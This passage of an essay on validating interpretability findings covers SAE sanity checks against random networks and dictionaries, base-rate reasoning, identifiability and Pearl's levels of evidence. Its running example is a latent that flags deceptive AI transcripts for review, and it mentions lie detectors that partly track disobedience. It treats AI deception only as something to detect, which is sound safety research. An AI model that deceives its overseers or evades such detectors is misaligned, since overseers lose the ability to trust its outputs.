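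*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same control to SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge whether the words marked in new texts were words that activated the latent. In the larger models, descriptions of latents from random networks did about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers also replaced the input with fresh noise for every word, the descriptions did no better than chance, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything.

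This is probably because a latent active on a single word is very easy to describe. A random network still treats each word consistently, so an SAE can find a latent for "dog" even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In trained networks, it spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect if those latents represented more abstract things. In random networks, most latents stayed tied to one or a few words, a difference the usual score had not shown.

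Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average description score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. They also mention two earlier studies with different results. In one, description scores distinguished a random single-layer network from a trained one, and in the other, SAEs found much more structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. They add that a random network still performs a simple kind of computation, which an SAE might be describing correctly.

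According to a comment under the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers thought the result was valid but partly due to the particular way descriptions were scored. The commenter wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The point about scoring limits how far the result applies to SAEs, but it is also a criticism of the benchmark, because other teams score descriptions in much the same way.

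### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. One version had random directions that training couldn't change. Another let the directions move a little, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder at random, so that training couldn't choose what made each latent active beyond setting a threshold. The researchers trained everything else as usual. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

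| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing facts | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of latents that had to stay near their random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those of the fully trained SAE. The researchers conclude that partly random SAEs match trained ones on the standard tests.

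On the probing test, where guessing would score 0.5, an SAE with fixed random directions got 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The dictionary had more than 73,000 latents, and among so many, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The test uses labels to select the best latent, so it will find them.

But "match" overstates the results as a whole. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each test (the directions-fixed version for probing and the near-random one for editing). No single random version did that well on both. An appendix reports that trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, where chance alone would produce one or two in each set.

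The near-random version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In this 2,304-dimensional network, a purely random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that feature, so the latents could still learn a lot in training. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. That is only slightly below the trained SAE's 0.720, so the paper's criticism of the editing test has some merit. Editing was clearly worse when the directions couldn't move at all.

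Chanin randomized both halves of an SAE, and it did much worse than the trained one on the same kinds of test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* always trained at least one half, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that the tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing, but often can't show whether an SAE has learned good directions. Chanin also warns that even his random SAE scored about 0.745 on probing. Compared with 0.5, that score might look like the work of a weak but meaningful SAE, so the right baseline is the random SAE's score.

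The paper's experiment with artificial data also supports its main point. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed the data well but missed most of the true features, finding mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43% of the true features, and 99.9% in an easier version where all features were equally common. On a real language model, however, TopK did no better against its random versions than the other designs did. A good result on artificial data is therefore also weak evidence about how a design will do on a real network.

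Random dictionaries can provide a baseline for other measurements too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* tests whether the directions of SAEs trained from different random seeds agree more than those of two random dictionaries. When SAEs are trained with too little compute, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while agreement is within 1.5% of the random level.

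*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. That conclusion is also right for a single latent. If the best latent from a random dictionary picks out deceptive transcripts as well as the latent labelled "deception", the company can still use either one, but the SAE's training has contributed nothing to the result. If the labelled latent does much better, the company has a reason to use it that an average over thousands of latents could not have provided.

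*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses people who think that practical usefulness makes controls and noise estimates unnecessary. It also takes a pragmatist view, but argues that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries without them. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

### Checks in order

The checks below combine Chanin's tests with the controls from the other papers. The checks that need no computing come first, because a benchmark that fails one of them isn't worth running.

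1. Write down the purpose, the benchmark, its settings and the baseline before seeing any results. For the deception latent, the purpose might be to choose 500 transcripts for review, and the score would be the number of lies among them.
2. Think of a feature that would score well and still be no use, such as a detector of admissions. Add examples on which it would fail.
3. Make sure that the test depends on the part of the feature you plan to use. If you want to steer, shuffle the directions and see whether the score falls.
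4. Run the test several times on the same feature or SAE. Work out the smallest reliable difference, and ignore anything smaller.
5. Try the test on cases where you know the answer. A perfect dictionary for an artificial network should get a better score than a flawed one, and a fully trained SAE should usually do better than a barely trained one.
6. Repeat the test with a random dictionary, and with a random network if the claim is about what the network has learned. Compare the feature with those scores as well as with guessing.
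7. Count every benchmark, setting and feature that you tried, including the ones you dropped. Allow for that number, or confirm the best result on new data.
8. Repeat the test when the model, the users or the topics change. A benchmark score covers only the conditions under which somebody measured it, not James's long run.

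## What success on a task shows about the feature

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" has passed all of these checks. It finds deceptive transcripts more reliably than the best latent from a random dictionary, and the difference is larger than the noise. A company then has a good reason to use it to choose transcripts for review. Many people would go further and say that the latent could hardly do so well unless the network represented deception there. Philosophers call this reasoning the no-miracles argument. Its strength depends mainly on how often a latent with the wrong label would pass the same test.

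### The no-miracles argument and its double use

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism by arguing that any other view would make the success of science look miraculous. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theories were far from true. We should prefer an ordinary explanation to such a coincidence, so our best theories are probably roughly true.

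Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two conclusions that people draw from a theory's success. One is that the theory is roughly true. For example, relativity is probably about right, because satellite navigation relies on it and works. The other is that the theory's terms, such as "electron", refer to real things. Hacking accepted that electrons are real without accepting any theory of them. Similarly, someone could believe that a latent corresponds to a real unit in the network and still doubt its label.

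Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice, first with the network in place of the theory. Like a theory, a trained network condenses a large amount of data and predicts new cases. Networks recognize images, play Go and write code so well that it would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to anything in the world. So their activations probably represent real things.

In the second use, a researcher's explanation takes the place of the theory, and the network takes the place of the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", which is the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Nobody can look this up to check an explanation against it. But they argue that an explanation probably matches it if two conditions hold. The explanation must predict the relevant information in the activations at every layer,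 and the activations must be representations by three criteria that they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- **Information.** The activations correlate with the property well enough for a probe to read it.
- **Use.** The network does its task less well when researchers remove that information.
- **Misrepresentation.** Researchers can make the network mistake an input for one that has the property, by copying in activations from an input that does.

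The first use is plausible, but it helps little with a particular latent. A network's success is evidence about the network as a whole and doesn't show which of the thousands of directions in an SAE's dictionary belong to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that a network may have memorized some answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics.

The second use is about the right thing, but few explanations meet its conditions. Predicting the activations at every layer is much harder than predicting which transcripts are deceptive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example that might qualify, an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic, in which it adds numbers and keeps the remainder. They note that some other explanations fit less well, and that substituting them for part of a model's computation noticeably changes its performance. They also suggest that the statistical tests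 researchers run may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

They also conclude that a network has only one ur-explanation. This doesn't seem to follow, because if two different explanations predict the activations equally well, the no-miracles argument supports both equally.

### Whether the argument applies to AI at all

*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) revises an argument that the same philosophers made two years earlier. The original argument was that an AI system that makes successful scientific predictions probably contains accurate representations of its subject. Their main example was AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. When it first entered the field's standard competition, its median error for the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of most atoms, while the runner-up's was 2.8. The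 philosophers claimed only that the no-miracles argument is as good for such systems as it is for scientific theories, not that it is sound.

They had to deal with several differences between networks and theories. A theory consists of statements that can be true or false, and a network doesn't, so they replaced truth with accuracy, which a map can also have. They also had to answer philosophers who think that nothing can represent anything unless somebody intends it to. They replied that, on the leading naturalistic theories, brains represent things without anyone's intending it, and a network could do the same.

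The third difference is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network. They answered that a scientific prediction doesn't come from a single theory either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence in 1846, he relied on Newton's laws and on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. The pattern puts the next planet after Uranus at about 39 times the earth's distance from the sun, but Neptune is at about 30. The prediction succeeded even though one of its ingredients was wrong, so its success is evidence for the ingredients together, not for each of them.

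This answer helps extend the argument to whole networks but weakens it for a single feature. The label "deception" is only one part of a procedure that also includes a layer, a threshold and a sample of transcripts. The procedure could succeed even if the label were wrong, just as Le Verrier succeeded with a wrong law.

The philosophers have since become less confident in their argument. In the abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the speaker expresses two doubts about whether the original version was as plausible as the traditional argument. The new version concludes only that successful systems contain "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. *Explaining AI's successes* illustrates this with GraphCast, a weather forecasting system, and adds that even anti-realists can accept the conclusion.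 This conclusion is easier to defend, but the new argument no longer supports labels such as "deception", which specify what a latent is about.

### Successful theories that were false

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the link between success and truth by listing once-successful theories that scientists now consider false, including the theories of phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He argued that if successful theories have so often been false, we have no reason to think that today's are roughly true. Unlike a traditional realist, Chang can reply that these theories were true to the extent that people succeeded by relying on them.

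Some realists reply that only novel predictions count, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit known facts. This requirement excludes some of Laudan's examples, but probably not phlogiston, which led Priestley to a correct novel prediction.

A better reply is to believe only the parts of a theory that its success depended on. Physicists kept Maxwell's equations, for instance, but dropped the ether. But if historians identify the important parts by looking at which ones survived, no evidence could count against the reply. Researchers who study networks don't have to wait to see which parts survive, because they can test whether a success depended on a latent by trying unrelated latents in its place.

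Interpretability already has a short list, like Laudan's, of features that did well on the first task people tried but were not what they seemed. The latent for "starts with S" was inactive on "short", the "living room" latent barely responded to the phrase in French, and several lie detectors were partly tracking disobedience. These cases alone don't show how strongly success on a task supports the claim that a feature is genuine. To judge that, one also needs to know how many false features failed the task and how common genuine features are among the candidates.

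### The base rate

Let $G$ mean that a latent represents what its label says, $I$ that it is an impostor, and $S$ that it succeeds on the task. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a successful latent is genuine is

$$P(G \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(S \mid G)\,P(G) + P(S \mid I)\,P(I)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 1,000 candidate latents, of which 300 are genuine, and that a genuine latent succeeds 90% of the time. Then 270 genuine latents will succeed. If the 700 impostors succeed 60% of the time, 420 of them will too, and only 39% of the successful latents will be genuine. If impostors succeed 10% of the time, only 70 of them will, and 79% of the successful latents will be genuine, even though each success looks the same to the team in both cases.

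The table gives the probability that a successful latent is genuine for some other starting points, again assuming that genuine latents succeed 90% of the time:

| Share of candidates that are genuine | Impostors succeed 60% of the time | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The no-miracles argument is persuasive because success seems unlikely if the theory is false. But even if only 10% of impostor latents succeed, a successful latent is probably an impostor when genuine ones are rare enough. Critics say the argument commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring this.

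Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the criticism assumes somebody has drawn a theory at random from a population of theories, and that the no-miracles argument doesn't allow this assumption. That seems a fair defence of physics, since physicists didn't arrive at relativity by sampling theories at random. But the base-rate objection is stronger for latents. An SAE produces tens of thousands of them at once, and a team picks one by some procedure, such as searching the labels for "deception", so it makes sense to ask how often that procedure picks a genuine one.

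A team can also learn something about the base rate from its own results. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, whose version of the argument Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, use the overall frequency of success. Rearranging the formula for how many candidates succeed gives

$$P(G) = \frac{P(S) - P(S \mid I)}{P(S \mid G) - P(S \mid I)}$$

If 34 of 100 latents succeed, and genuine latents succeed 90% of the time and impostors 10%, the share of genuine latents is $(0.34 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.30$, and a successful latent has a 79% chance of being genuine. If impostors instead succeed 30% of the time, under 7% of the latents are genuine, and a successful one has only an 18% chance of being genuine. So the frequency of success helps, but the team also needs to know how often impostors succeed.

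Random directions and random dictionaries give an estimate of how often impostors succeed, but it is usually too low. The impostors most likely to succeed track something that accompanies deception, like talk of secrets, and a random control includes few of those. Suppose 70% of the impostors have nothing to do with deception and succeed 5% of the time, while the other 30% track something that accompanies it and succeed 90% of the time. The average impostor success rate is then 30.5%. If 30% of the candidates are genuine and those succeed 90% of the time, a successful latent has a 56% chance of being genuine. A team that measured only random directions would use 5% instead of 30.5% and get 89%.

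Repeating a weak test doesn't help much either. If impostors succeed 60% of the time and their chances on each test are independent, two successes raise the probability from 0.30 to only 0.49. It takes six such successes to raise it more than one success on a test that impostors pass 10% of the time. If every impostor that passes one test also passes the others, the probability stays at 0.39 no matter how many tests the team runs. The team should therefore look for a test that the most plausible impostor would fail, such as an honest text about secrets.

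### Identifiability

Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using probabilities. They object that success on a proxy task proves little until it rules out the explanations that would fail at the real goal. These explanations are the impostors in the calculation above.

They describe the problem in terms of identifiability, a concept from statistics. Hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish form an equivalence class. Something is identifiable if the evidence settles it, even if it can't single out one hypothesis within the class. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never show which one is magnetized, but a magnet will.

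Which labels fit a feature equally well depends heavily on the texts that researchers compare. Suppose they look for an honesty direction using honest and dishonest texts, and all the honest ones happen to be formal. Then "honesty" and "formality" fit the evidence equally well. Adding more texts of the same kind won't separate the two labels, but a few honest texts full of slang would. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the label as a property of the direction and the set of texts together, not of the direction alone.

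Researchers can sometimes prove in advance what a method will separate. Joshi and three other researchers have developed sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the combinations of concepts that change are varied enough, the method is guaranteed to give each concept that varies its own latent, although the order and scale of the latents remain arbitrary. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. The guarantee doesn't establish that the network computes with the concepts, which researchers need interventions to test. They also have to check that the real data meet the theorem's assumptions.

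Joshi and colleagues cite the poor performance of SAE probes under distribution shift as a failure of identification rather than of SAEs as such, because they think the training data did not determine which features should generalize. This can be only part of the explanation, since the dense probes in that study were trained on the same texts and generalized better. When several solutions fit the training data, the one a probe learns depends on the method's built-in biases, and the SAE probes' bias toward using few latents led to solutions that generalized less well.

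### The pragmatist's reply

A pragmatist can accept most of this and reply that someone with a particular purpose needs to rule out only the impostors that would fail to serve that purpose.

Joshi and colleagues provide some support for this reply with a table of how much identification different tasks may need:

| Task | What the evidence must determine | What may remain unsettled |
|---|---|---|
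| Sorting texts into two classes | The concepts, up to any reversible linear mixing and shift | Which latent stands for which concept |
| Steering | The group of directions that belongs to a concept | How to divide the group into single directions |
| Editing a fact | Each element separately | Only the order and scale of the elements |

An SAE's dictionary can be good enough for detecting a concept but too mixed for editing it. Suppose a network represents deception by a number $c_1$ and secrecy by a number $c_2$, but the SAE learns the mixtures $z_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $z_2 = c_1 - c_2$. A classifier can recover deception perfectly from the two latents, because $(z_1 + z_2)/2 = c_1$. For a text that is deceptive but not secretive, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$, both latents equal 1. Someone who takes $z_1$ for the deception latent and sets it to zero changes $c_1$ to 0.5 and $c_2$ to −0.5. This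 removes only half of the deception and also changes the network's representation of secrecy.

The table is a proposal, not a result. Joshi and colleagues list the minimum requirements for reliable steering and editing as one of their open questions, and someone who steers with a single latent may need more than the right group of directions.

They are also closer to the pragmatist than their criticism suggests, and Peirce would have had little objection to their views on equivalence and identifiability. In an appendix, they treat two representations as equivalent for their purposes if both behave identically under every interaction available to the researcher. They describe identifiability as a matter of what structure researchers can recover, not what entities exist.

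The remaining dispute is about how much the task includes. The evidence has to rule out fewer impostors for "choosing transcripts from this customer-service model" than for "detecting deception in next year's model". Joshi and colleagues use "transportability", a term from causal inference, for the question of when an effect found in one setting will hold in another. They point out that edits to a model's facts can fail when someone paraphrases the question, and that steering vectors can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. The pragmatist's reply therefore works when somebody has written down and tested the conditions of the purpose, but not when they test a narrow task and then claim success at a broad one.

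Sometimes the evidence establishes a less specific claim than the one researchers started with. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a larger pattern, as a hypothesis that later evidence may overturn. One of their examples is the unstable latents that cover much the same region of activation space in every SAE. A researcher could be confident that the network uses that region without believing in any particular latent in it.

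### What losing to a baseline shows

Failure on a task, like success, may be only weak evidence about whether a feature is real. Most failures in the literature are losses to a baseline, and a real feature can lose to a baseline for several reasons.

A dense probe used as a baseline reads all the activations, including whatever a single latent reads, so it can outperform the latent even if the latent is one of the network's own units. This is especially likely when the property depends on many features at once, as harmful intent may.

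The baseline may also work through the feature. Instructing a model to be honest could reduce its lies by changing its activity along an honesty direction. Prompting would then beat steering, perhaps because the model changes that direction by the right amount at each token while the researcher adds the same amount everywhere. The researcher could check this by giving the instruction while holding the direction at its usual values. If the instruction stops working, the direction was probably part of how it worked. (Direct damage from holding the direction fixed could have the same effect, so the check needs a control direction too.)

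A latent may also score poorly because the SAE has found a real feature inaccurately. If the latent's direction is halfway between the feature's direction and an unrelated one, the poor score is evidence against the dictionary, not against the feature's existence.

How much a loss should lower anyone's confidence depends on how often a genuine feature would have lost. Starting again from a 30% chance that the latent is genuine, and using invented rates:

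| The latent loses to | A genuine latent would lose | An impostor would lose | Chance that it is genuine after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong baseline on an ordinary task | 80% of the time | 90% | 0.28 |
| A strong baseline on a task that should favour latents | 40% | 90% | 0.16 |
| A random direction | 5% | 50% | 0.04 |

On an ordinary task, a latent's loss to a dense probe is almost no evidence about whether the feature exists. DeepMind's task of detecting harmful requests was closer to the second row, because the team chose it expecting SAEs to do well. In both cases, even if the feature exists, the loss is a good reason to use the dense probe as the detector, unless the latent adds something to it.

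Losing to a random direction is much worse, because a direction that represents deception ought to affect deception more than an arbitrary one does.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished association, intervention and counterfactuals. Detection gives evidence of association and steering gives evidence from intervention. Each level requires stronger evidence than the one before it. They use the example of a model that refuses some requests:

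| Evidence | What one may say | What one may not yet say |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
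| For one prompt that got past the model's defences, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal on that occasion | The same change would work on other prompts |

If changing a component changes the behaviour, as in the second row, the component is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish what the component does. They compare studies of zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but the singing recovered after the region was permanently destroyed. The temporary silencing had apparently disturbed other regions that depend on this one, so its effect didn't directly measure what the region itself does.

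Conversely, a small effect from ablating an attention head doesn't prove that the network wasn't using it, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. One such test is to subtract a deception direction and check that true statements stay definite.

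Counterfactual claims concern a single case, such as whether the model would have refused this request if one feature had been inactive. In Pearl's method, researchers evaluate such a claim in three steps. They use what happened to infer any hidden factors that contributed to it, change the one thing they are asking about, and work out the result with the hidden factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its activations at the fifth layer had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They hold that copying in those activations performs only the second step, so most claims presented as counterfactual are about interventions.

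This seems too strict for that example. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, a network is a deterministic function, and researchers can repeat an experiment on it exactly. If they rerun the same prompt with the fifth layer changed and any random choices fixed, the output answers their question, with no hidden factors left to infer. Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the question is about a concept. To find out what the model would have done if it had not represented a request as harmful, researchers must know which change to the activations makes only that difference. Rerunning the network can't show which change that is, because the answer depends on what the feature represents.

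Joshi and colleagues used these three levels in their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned a level to the method behind each claim and a level to the claim's wording. A claim had a gap if its wording was at a higher level than its method. Of the 185 claims the model could score, 53.5% had a gap, with a margin of error from about 44% to 63%. Most gaps were one level, typically because researchers had intervened on a network and then called what they found "the circuit", as if there could be no other. In 12.4% of the claims the gap was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and report that the model "encodes" something.

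The figure is rough. Seven language models repeated the scoring, and their agreement on the wording was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. The sample wasn't random, and a cautious phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Excluding gaps that rested only on conventional wording, such as the word "the", lowered the share to 47%.

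Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy. One well-known paper in their sample claimed to have fully worked out a network's algorithm, which its method could not establish, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Papers about practical applications had fewer gaps on average than papers about circuits (35% against 64%), although the sample included only seven application papers. Joshi and colleagues single out two papers for careful wording. One of them, the study of misuse probes for Gemini, reported how well its probes performed and made no claim about what the model represents.
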